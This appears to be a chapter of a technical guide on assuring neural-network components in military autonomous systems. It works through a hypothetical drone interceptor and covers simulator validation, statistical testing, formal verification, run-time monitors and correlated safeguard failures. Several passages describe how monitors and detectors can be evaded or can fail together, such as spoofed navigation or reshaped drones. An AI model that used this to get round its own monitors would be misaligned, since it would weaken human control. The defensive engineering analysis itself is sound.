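### Check the simulator before relying on it

Simulators can create conditions that would be too rare or dangerous to arrange in live tests, such as a glider crossing the base during a drone attack. The Department of Defense advises running the system's actual software in the simulator, with realistic sensor inputs and timing. It also requires projects to validate the simulator for its intended use. But validation needs real data, which are scarcest for the conditions testers most want to simulate. The department acknowledges in its guidebook that validation methods cannot make up for a complete lack of live tests.

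How realistic a simulator must be depends on what is being tested. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of companies that test self-driving systems, cites engineers who explain that a simulator suitable for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. For the interceptor, simple graphics are enough to check whether the launcher obeys a veto, but not whether the classifier can recognise a helicopter in haze.

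One direct way to check a simulator is to recreate its scenes in reality and compare the results. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) describes such a check for a system that interprets pictures of a car's interior. The researchers rebuilt 53 simulated scenes in a real car and reported a validity rate of 89 per cent, based on how often the system's results agreed. That rate is good enough for using a simulator to suggest where to look for failures, but far too low for measuring an error rate of 1 in 1,000, because disagreements between simulation and reality would be about 100 times as common as the errors.

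A component can also produce the same result in simulation and in the real world for different reasons. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) gives the example of a steering network that chooses the same angle on a real road and on its simulated copy. It may rely on lane markings on the real road and on faults in the artificial sky in the simulation. An interceptor's classifier might likewise recognise simulated drones by their unnaturally sharp edges. Testers can check for this by covering parts of the real and simulated images and comparing which parts affect the output.

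Radar engineers can check a simulator's realism indirectly. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains target recognisers on images from two radar simulators, then tests them on real radar images. The simulator that produces the better recognisers is presumably closer to reality in the respects that matter for the task. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) cites earlier recognisers that relied on simulated images and scored from 55 to almost 95 per cent on real ones. The methods and data differed, so the figures cannot be used to rank the simulators, but the wide range is a good reason to require a test on real images every time.

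A simulator that is good for training may be poor for testing. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, reports that varied pictures often help training more than realistic ones. Developers can use strange colours and impossible backgrounds to teach a network to ignore them. But to estimate how often the network will fail over a particular base, a tester needs pictures that resemble that base, with each kind of scene appearing about as often as it would in real use.

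### Look for ways round six million tracks

Nobody can collect six million tracks for one version of the interceptor, so its builders have to support the claim for the whole system indirectly. Every indirect method replaces some of the tracks with assumptions.

The most obvious method is to divide the claim and test each safeguard against its own share. With no failures allowed, this takes 2,995 tracks for the classifier, 299 classifier mistakes for the monitor to catch, and 59 wrongful engagements for the operator to veto. Those 59 must be cases that got past both the classifier and the monitor, and finding them would take 5.9 million tracks if both fail at their permitted rates. Dividing the claim therefore saves almost no testing unless the team assumes that the safeguards fail independently or creates the difficult cases artificially.

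Directed search finds such cases quickly. A program runs a test in the simulator, uses the result to choose a harder one, and repeats. It might begin with a paraglider at noon and gradually lower the sun until the classifier fails. In the car-interior study, *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*, directed search was substantially better than random testing at finding failures.

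Directed search looks for failures on purpose, so the number it finds does not show how often failures will happen. A search that finds none is reassuring only if the simulator is realistic and the search is good enough to find failures that exist. One way to check the search is to run it on a classifier with a known weakness. Directed search is most useful before the final test, while developers can still fix the failures it finds.

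Importance sampling does produce an error rate. Testers include difficult tracks more often than they occur in reality, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

weight = share of real traffic ÷ share of the test

Suppose 1 per cent of real tracks are difficult, and the team makes them half of a 2,000-track test. Each difficult track gets a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5, or 0.02. If the classifier makes 50 mistakes on difficult tracks and none on the others, its estimated error rate is 50 × 0.02 ÷ 2,000, or 1 in 2,000. That is within the limit, and the team has seen enough mistakes to study them.

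To estimate the error rate, the team must know what share of real tracks are difficult. If the share is 3 per cent, the error rate is 1.5 in 1,000 and the classifier exceeds the limit. The team must also know which tracks are difficult. Seeing no mistakes on 1,000 ordinary tracks rules out only error rates above about 3 in 1,000, so an unsuspected weakness on those tracks could still push the overall rate over the limit. In war, an enemy can make difficult tracks the norm, and the peacetime weights then no longer apply.

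Bayesian methods let the team count earlier evidence, such as simulations or tests of a previous version. In a simple form, the team decides that this evidence is worth b tracks without a mistake. If the classifier then makes no mistakes on n new tracks, the probability that its error rate exceeds p is:

(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ

If b is 2,000, the team needs only 995 new tracks to be 95 per cent sure that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. This is reasonable if the old and new tests are comparable, but retraining may have changed how the network behaves, and simulated tracks may be too easy. If each old track should count for only a quarter of its original weight, b falls to 500 and the team needs 2,495 new tracks.

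Developers have an obvious interest in choosing a large b, so the team should publish its reasons for the value it chose and show the result with and without the earlier evidence. For the whole budget, 2,995 new tracks would be enough only if the earlier evidence were equivalent to almost six million tracks. An official who accepted that calculation would be relying almost entirely on what the team believed before the test.

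## Prove properties of a neural network mathematically

Testing on recorded tracks covers only the inputs in those recordings, while formal verification covers every input in a chosen region, including inputs nobody has recorded or imagined. An engineer specifies the region and a property that the outputs must have, and a program called a verifier searches for an input that violates the property. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for that region. If it finds one, the engineer can study this counterexample. The verifier may also run out of time before reaching either result.

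A proof holds for every input in a specified region, however rarely each one occurs, so an enemy who chooses the worst input in that region still cannot break the property. But the proof covers only the region and property that the engineer wrote down, and writing them down is the hardest part for a weapon that recognises aircraft.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden nodes, which use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

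h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to work out a range for each node in turn. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and so does h₂. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2, which is correct but too wide a range to prove the property.

The range is too wide because the calculation treats the two nodes as unrelated. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when the inputs are the other way round. Splitting the problem according to which input is larger removes the difficulty:

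- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = 0 and the output is x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then h₁ = 0 and the output is x₂ − x₁, which is at most 1.

Every input belongs to at least one of these cases, which proves that the output never exceeds 1. If the limit had been 0.8, the verifier could have returned the counterexample x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

A better bound can sometimes make the split unnecessary. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing each node with its line gives:

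output ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel out, which they could not do when each node had only a range. The best verifiers use these sloping bounds. In deeper networks, however, the gaps between the bounds and the real functions add up, so the verifiers still need to split.

Verifiers therefore combine bounding with splitting into cases. A verifier first bounds the output. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier picks a node and bounds the output separately for positive and negative inputs to that node. Splitting on all n nodes can produce 2ⁿ cases, which is only 4 for the network above but about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one with 300 nodes. Tight bounds save work by settling many cases at once. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network.

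### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues were working on ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The developers trained 45 small networks as a possible replacement, which together took up less than three megabytes.

Each network has 300 ReLU nodes in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The system picks one of the 45 networks according to its previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation.

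Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these could not rule out errors at untested points. Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. It allows a node's output to be wrong during the search and repairs it later. Only after repairing the same node five times does it split the problem into two cases, one with the node active and one with it inactive. Often, after it had split on about 10 per cent of the nodes, the bounds determined which case applied to each of the others.

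| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41; timed out on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1; refuted for 35 |
| If the intruder is close ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
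| If the intruder is close ahead and moving away more slowly, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
| Six other properties | 1 for each property | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 timed out |

Reluplex produced 130 proofs and 36 refutations in about ten days of computing, and left five questions open. The researchers later judged 35 of the refutations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other refutation exposed a real error, in which a network disagreed with the original table. The researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

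Larger input regions took much longer to check. In a separate experiment, Katz and colleagues tested whether one network's advice stayed the same when every input changed by up to a set amount from a starting point. For one starting point, the proof took six seconds, but it took four hours when they allowed changes ten times as large.

### What verifiers can do now

Verifiers have since become much faster. Researchers compare them each year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part that year. Eleven took part in 2026. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning program, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94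 per cent, each with either a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters (mostly weights) | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 of 18 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | About 9,400 | 177 of 200 |
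| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | About 3,100 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all by counterexample |

The ACAS Xu problems use the same ten properties as in 2017. Three programs solved all the problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, or at most six hours in total.

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 2,000 times larger than the transformers, but some of its problems allow only one pixel to change. The transformer problems allow every pixel value to change slightly, the transformers use more complicated functions, and the problem-setters had removed the easiest cases. The traffic sign results should worry anyone building a recogniser, because α,β-CROWN found a permitted change that altered the network's answer in 36 of the 45 problems, and no program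 proved any of these networks safe against the changes allowed.

Verifiers also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may be correct, but in the competition a false proof can be caught only if another program finds a counterexample, and the problem-setters had already removed most pictures for which counterexamples were easy to find. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems.

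A project should therefore run at least two verifiers, preferably ones that don't share code. A better remedy would be for each verifier to output a proof that a simpler program could check, and the competition's organisers hope to require this eventually. Such proofs would help with programs like vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool and which came second with no recorded wrong answers.

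Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a weapon rounds the result of each calculation, so an output that the verifier finds to be just within a limit may fall outside it in the weapon. The team should also verify the version of the network stored in the weapon, not just the original.

### Prove what the vehicle will do

Each ACAS Xu proof concerns a single piece of advice. The property about an approaching intruder covers only distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with both aircraft flying at more than 950 feet per second. At the same height, they would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help. Whether they avoid a collision depends on earlier advice and how the aircraft respond to it. Closed-loop verification therefore analyses the network, the vehicle and its surroundings together over time.

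Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this for the prototype networks by working backwards from collisions. They defined a collision as any state in which the aircraft were at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. For each group of such states, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to see whether their advice would have led to the collision. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the group was unreachable. If they reached a state in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, they had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

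To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings, then used finer rounding whenever they could not prove safety. They also assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable assumptions, they found collisions when using the original, unrounded networks. Earlier proofs about single pieces of advice had not ruled out such collisions. The networks were early prototypes, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

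Engineers can also work forwards from every state the vehicle might be in, a method called reachability analysis. They calculate every command the network could give, apply the equations of motion to find every state the vehicle could reach next, and repeat the process from those states. If none of the states they find is unsafe, the vehicle is safe for the period analysed.

The difficulty seen in the small network grows with each step. Suppose an underwater vehicle is within one metre of its planned line and its controller halves the error at each step. After ten steps, the vehicle will be within about a millimetre of the line. A calculation that treats the position and the correction as unrelated must allow for a first correction of up to half a metre in the wrong direction, so it can show only that the vehicle is within 1.5 metres of the line after one step and within 58 metres after ten.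 *POLAR-Express* (2023) therefore stresses keeping track of how the quantities depend on one another, both around the control loop and from step to step.

A case study from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme involves an underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable and avoids obstacles. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, the vehicle is based on the low-cost BlueROV, has no satellite navigation and relies on sonar. Ocean currents push it, and engineers only partly know how it will move in response.

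*Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020) describes an underwater vehicle with a similar task and two learned components. One network labels each pixel of a sonar image as pipeline, seafloor or obstacle. The other, a two-layer network trained by reinforcement learning, uses this information and the vehicle's state to steer. The steering network is much better suited to reachability analysis, because it is small and engineers can describe the vehicle's motion with equations.

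Those equations need to allow for uncertainty. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) notes that researchers typically assume they know exactly how a vehicle moves, whereas it includes noise in both the measurements and the motion. In the DARPA case, engineers used online reachability, repeating the analysis during the mission. A computer can work out where the vehicle might be over the next few seconds from its latest position and an estimate of the current. The short period keeps the sets small, but the computer must finish in time, and the vehicle needs a safe action if a set touches an obstacle.

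The engineers verified properties of the sonar network and "aspects of the overall closed-loop system", but they did not prove that the vehicle will never hit anything. Any such proof also depends on assumptions, such as a maximum current, that may not hold at sea. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) describes monitors that check such assumptions. Northrop Grumman helped to develop the underwater vehicle simulator used in the paper.

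For the hypothetical base-defence interceptor, closed-loop verification could be most useful for the flight controller. If a small network steers the interceptor using its height, speed and climb rate, engineers could try to prove that the interceptor never climbs above a set ceiling in winds up to a stated strength. Such a proof would be evidence that it stays below the height at which airliners fly, but engineers would need flight tests to check the equations of motion used in the proof.

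### Why "crewed aircraft" is not a region of pixels

Although an engineer can write "below 500 metres" as an inequality, nobody can write "this picture contains a crewed aircraft" as limits on pixel values. Suppose one picture shows a dark helicopter on the left of a bright sky, and another shows it on the right. If the minimum and maximum values for each pixel allow both pictures, the pixels in both places can be either dark or bright. Those limits therefore also allow a picture in which all these pixels are bright, which shows an empty sky.

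More complicated regions might exclude the empty sky, but someone would have to define them for every aircraft type, angle, distance and weather condition. An engineer who could do that could program the definition directly instead of training a classifier. The classifier's requirement also concerns how often it makes mistakes in real traffic, and a proof about a region does not account for how often each picture occurs. Formal verification therefore suits controllers with a few measurable inputs much better than it suits perception, and statistical testing remains the main evidence for the classifier.

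### Prove something smaller about perception

Researchers can still prove that small changes to a particular picture will not alter its label. For the invented interceptor, a team could take a correctly labelled picture of a glider and prove that the label stays the same if every pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. The proof rules out all attacks that make only such changes to that picture, including ones nobody has thought of.

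The team could combine such proofs with a statistical test. If it picked 2,995 crewed aircraft tracks at random, and the classifier labelled every picture in them correctly, with a proof for each picture, the team could be 95 per cent confident that changes of that size can cause errors in fewer than 1 track in 1,000. With 200 pictures per track and 100 seconds per proof, the proofs would take nearly two years on one computer, or about a week on 100.

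Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. Present networks are too inaccurate, even when developers train them to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe leading examples trained to sort small photographs into ten classes:

| Largest change allowed to each pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct on unchanged pictures | Correct, with proof that no allowed change alters the label |
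|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 8 | 57% | 35% |

A classifier that is wrong about one unchanged picture in six is far too inaccurate for a weapon that may mistake only 1 aircraft in 1,000. The image changes covered by the proofs are also small compared with what happens outdoors. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 problems in another set from the competition, in which the camera moves, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre either way. At that size, covering one metre of movement in a single direction would take 50,000 proofs, and an aircraft can cross many metres between two pictures. These proofs help against small digital alterations, but they do little to protect against fog, a new camera angle or a drone painted to look like a glider.

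Engineers can also put a learned model of the camera in front of the network. In the taxiing problems, an image generator produces a picture for the controller from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Engineers can then state the region in metres and degrees, and verify the generator and controller as one network. α,β-CROWN solved all 60 of these problems. It also solved 20 of 21 problems in which a generator draws a car at a given distance and a second network estimates that distance.

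This solves the problem of how to write the property. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, and two numbers cannot represent every shadow, puddle and patch of snow on a taxiway. If the interceptor's team trained a generator without pictures of powered paragliders, it could prove that the classifier handles every generated picture correctly, and the interceptor could still shoot down a powered paraglider. The team would have to validate the generator like any other simulator, which again depends on samples.

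Engineers can also prove properties of the conventional software around the network, which avoids the need to reason about pixels. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes an underwater vehicle with a safety component called the Last Response Engine, which monitors the vehicle and enforces limits on its behaviour. The researchers used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a model of this component can never deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next step. They used the proof as evidence in the vehicle's safety case. A component that never gets stuck may still enforce the wrong limit, so the safety case also needs evidence that the limits are right and that the real software matches the model.

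The invented interceptor's team could similarly try to prove that the launcher never fires after receiving a veto. The proof would involve a few signals and rules instead of millions of weights, and it would remain valid after the team retrained the classifier, as long as the launcher's software stayed the same. It would not protect a helicopter's crew if the operator failed to recognise the aircraft and never sent the veto.

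## Limit the damage with run-time monitors and fallbacks

Neither tests nor proofs can establish that a classifier will recognise every aircraft, so engineers also limit the damage its mistakes can do. In an approach called run-time assurance, they put a simpler mechanism between the learned component and the launcher, motor or control surfaces, and let that mechanism overrule the learned component. Engineers can verify the simpler mechanism by conventional methods, which they cannot do for the neural network.

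### How a simple mechanism limits a complex one

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which engineers first proposed as a safe way to try out new controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the learned component stays in control only while the conditions that justify trusting it hold.

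Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that a team can change the main controller without verifying the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend on how the controller works. This especially helps a project that retrains its network four times a year. They also warn that a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattack. If a simple controller could do the whole job, the team should use that instead.

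A monitor that waits until the system breaks a limit is too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but cannot avoid doing so. The monitor has to switch while the fallback can still work. For a vehicle that approaches a boundary at speed v, can slow down at a rate a, and takes a time t to respond, the distance needed is:

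vt + v²/2a

Suppose the invented interceptor must stay below 500 metres. It is climbing at 60 metres per second, can slow its climb by 30 metres per second every second, and takes half a second to respond. It will climb 30 metres before it responds and another 60 while it slows to a stop, so the monitor must step in at 410 metres. If the response takes a full second, the monitor must step in at 380 metres. The delay includes reading the sensors, calculating, sending the command and moving the fins, and the team should use the longest delay it can expect, not the average.

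For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out the safe region in advance. For a more complicated one, the on-board computer repeatedly simulates the fallback from the vehicle's current position and switches to it just before the simulated path would break a limit. The prediction gets less accurate the further ahead the computer simulates.

The switching rule must also specify when the monitor returns control to the network. If it does so as soon as the interceptor drops below 410 metres, the network may immediately make the interceptor climb again, and control could switch repeatedly between the network and the fallback. A latched monitor keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as a descent to 350 metres or a reset by a person.

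Two fallbacks may also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. A system that deals with the worse danger first will avoid the ground but may cross the boundary. An interceptor that turns away from an airliner could head towards a town, so the team needs to test the fallbacks together.

### What a monitor can check

Fixed limits on place and time are the easiest to enforce. The interceptor's monitor could forbid flight above 500 metres or more than three kilometres from the base, and disarm the warhead after 40 seconds. The monitor needs only a position and a clock to enforce these limits, however badly the classifier performs. But an enemy who can falsify the interceptor's satellite navigation can make it cross the position limits undetected, so the monitor should have another way to check the interceptor's position.

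Other monitors check whether the learned component's outputs are physically and logically possible. Such a monitor could reject the label "drone" for an object that flies at 250 metres per second or sends a valid identification code. This works well for airliners but less well for a slow helicopter with its transponder off. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most run-time assurance protects the vehicle and does not assess the high-level commands it receives. An interceptor with only that protection could stay within every flight limit while pursuing a misidentified helicopter.

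Monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs, called out-of-distribution detectors, are harder to build. Sometimes an ordinary sensor is enough, such as a light meter that detects when it is too dark for a daytime camera. For subtler differences, engineers score how far each input departs from the training data and use familiar examples to set a threshold. The monitor triggers the fallback when an input's score exceeds that threshold.

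Bloomfield and colleagues describe one way to produce such a score, in which the network learns to output a confidence value c, between 0 and 1, beside its prediction P. During training, the program replaces the prediction with a mixture of P and the true answer T before measuring the error:

cP + (1 − c)T

Low confidence brings the mixture closer to the true answer, but the program also penalises low confidence. Training therefore favours it only where the prediction is likely to be wrong. The resulting confidence score is not a probability, so testers have to find a suitable threshold by experiment and repeat the process whenever the network changes.

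Another method estimates confidence by making small changes to the parts of a picture that most affect the label. If 60 of 100 altered copies keep the label "drone", the confidence is 0.6. This detects unstable labels but can miss unfamiliar objects, because the network may give such an object the same wrong label in every copy.

Both methods could fail on a powered paraglider that looks like a drone, because the picture may not look unusual. But a new model of enemy drone may look very unusual. If the interceptor holds fire at anything unfamiliar, the enemy can get through by changing the shape of its drones. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that an attacker could push the confidence value out of its permitted range to force a system into a degraded state. When a weapon detects something unfamiliar, it is therefore better to consult another sensor than to ignore the object.

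### Confidence scores that take account of the weather

Recent work tries to make confidence scores reflect the conditions around the system. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for the obstacle detector in a self-parking car. They run the detector's neural network several times on the same picture, with some nodes switched off at random, and treat large differences between the outputs as a sign of uncertainty. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines this uncertainty measure with estimates of how well the training data and tests cover the current conditions. If the sensors detect rain, the program recalculates how likely the detector is to work correctly.

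The researchers ran the method in a driving simulator, where it calculated scores while a script changed the weather. They do not report whether low scores predicted missed pedestrians, or whether acting on the scores prevented any collisions. Experts supplied many of the starting probabilities. The researchers also used simulated drives to refine the limits of the operational design domain, but two rules in their example contradict each other, because one can put a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in dry weather inside the domain while the other puts it outside. An interceptor's builders could use such a score to decide when to ask for a second sensor reading, but they should compare the scores with real classifier mistakes before letting them affect a decision to fire.

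### The system that pulls F-16s out of dives

The best evidence that run-time assurance can save lives comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has no learned components. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona during a turn of nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was shouting over the radio for him to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

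Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reported several years ago that the collision-avoidance system had saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since entering service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these. According to Aviation Week, the US Navy will also fit it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets.

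Hobbs and colleagues list the design requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The system must not act during landing or refuelling, or when a system it depends on has failed. A faulty navigation unit, for example, could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

The order matters because a pilot who distrusts the system will switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably be enough. In a 1995 study of when an intervention would feel unnecessary, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From the results, the designers decided that Auto GCAS should intervene only when less than 1.5 seconds remained before it would be too late to recover. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

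The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that the system's developers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures over 103 test flights. If each recovery were an independent trial, this would rule out failure rates above about 1 in 560 at 95 per cent confidence. This bound does not cover false alarms in ordinary flying, which the designers had to study separately.

Auto GCAS had an easier task than an interceptor's monitor. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and pulling up is almost always the right response. The interceptor's altitude limit is similar enough for the same method to work well. Checking whether a target is a crewed aircraft is much harder, because the monitor has to identify a moving object from imperfect sensor data.

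### Learned pilots in the X-62A

Testers can use safety pilots to protect an aircraft whose controller keeps changing. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that learned agents flew in mock dogfights, carried safety pilots who could take over from the agents. The teams changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of flight-critical software per flight, so repeating a full conventional certification each time would have been impractical.

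*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses the hazards of a similar proposed test, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. A run-time monitor would prevent collisions, and a safety pilot would stand ready to take control. Extra space between the aircraft would give the safety pilot time to recover if the monitor failed. The testers would simulate every scenario before flying it, and a human pilot would fly the aircraft to and from the test area.

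In September 2024 the X-62A also tested a smoother kind of fallback, which Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call Guardrails. Instead of switching abruptly, it mixes the pilot's command with a safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

When the aircraft is far from a limit, λ is almost 0 and the pilot flies normally. As the aircraft approaches one, λ rises to 1. The fallback is a level turn through 180 degrees, and the computer continually predicts whether the aircraft could still complete it safely.

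In 14 tests over five flights, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude (18,700 and 22,700 feet), area and g-force (0.2 and 4 g). Singletary and colleagues report success in all 14 tests, though the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The mathematical model assumes that the aircraft never overshoots the commanded g-force, but the real aircraft did. A team should therefore set a monitor's limits tighter than the ones the system must stay within.

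Those tests used a human pilot rather than a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related filter that kept a learned controller within its limits in a simulation of the X-62A. The dogfights with learned agents also left out much of real combat. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft does not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative enemies. An agent that flies safely with accurate position data may fly badly when an enemy jams its radar.

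### What the British regulator asks for

Britain's military air regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, also recommends conventional monitors. Its *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) gives guidance on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. The authority acknowledges that the lack of detailed low-level requirements is a problem, and that it cannot yet prescribe a solution "without architectural mitigation". It has no standard set of tests that would make a learned component acceptable by itself, so it wants applicants to make the system less dependent on that component.

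For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a formal request for the authority to agree how the project will assure the AI. For uncertified drones, the authority recommends talking to it early and scales its scrutiny to the danger to people. The guidance asks applicants to:

- set performance targets for the intended conditions, and demonstrate them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure;
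- check whether existing targets are still suitable if AI replaces software or a person;
- include the AI's risks in the safety case, along with the uncertainty in any estimates of them;
- keep early models fixed after training and use them within a defined operational design domain;
- use conventionally developed monitors to limit the system's behaviour.

The authority expects systems that adapt during use to cause significant certification problems. For drones of this kind, it suggests safety nets, manual overrides and kill switches. It also expects projects to plan for abnormal behaviour that testing missed.

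This is sensible advice, but it leaves the hardest decisions to each project. The authority does not specify how reliable a monitor must be or how to show that it will work when the learned component fails. A team could follow the guidance and still add a monitor that fails in the same conditions as the learned component, such as fog.

### When the safeguards fail together

The invented interceptor's budget allows failure rates of 1 in 1,000 for the classifier, 1 in 100 for the monitor and 1 in 20 for the operator. Suppose that 1 per cent of aircraft fly past with their transponders off in poor visibility. In those conditions, the classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the monitor fails 50 per cent of the time. Both do much better on other tracks, so each still meets its limit on average:

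| In one year | Transponder off, poor visibility | All other tracks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft tracks | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |
| Tracks the classifier gets wrong | 10 | 10 | 20, or 1 in 1,000 |
| Tracks on which the monitor would fail | 100 | 100 | 200, or 1 in 100 |
| Tracks on which both fail | 5 | 0.05 | About 5 |
| Wrongful engagements after the operator's veto | 0.25 | 0.0025 | About 0.25 |

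The interceptor would wrongly engage an aircraft about once every four years, or 25 times as often as the budget allows. Almost all the risk comes from 1 per cent of the traffic. The estimate assumes that the operator does as well in poor visibility as in clear weather, so the true rate could be higher.

The monitor's figure of 1 in 100 comes from the wrong test. The testers took all the aircraft tracks, gave the monitor a false "drone" label for each, and counted how often it failed to block the shot. The budget depends instead on the share of the classifier's actual mistakes that the monitor misses, which here is about 5 of 20, or 25 per cent. Collecting the 299 mistakes needed to confirm a rate of 1 in 100 would take 15 years at one base, so a team might understandably use ordinary tracks. But one year's 20 mistakes would almost certainly be enough to reveal a miss rate as high as 25 per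 cent.

Adding a second copy of the same monitor would achieve nothing, because it would fail on the same tracks. *GURU* (2026) reports that the nuclear industry also worries about software faults common to identical copies, and that its established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different sensors or algorithms to reduce shared failures. The interceptor's team could add a radar that estimates an object's size and speed and works in fog. To bring the risk back within the budget, the radar would have to stop about 96 per cent of the wrongful engagements that now get through.

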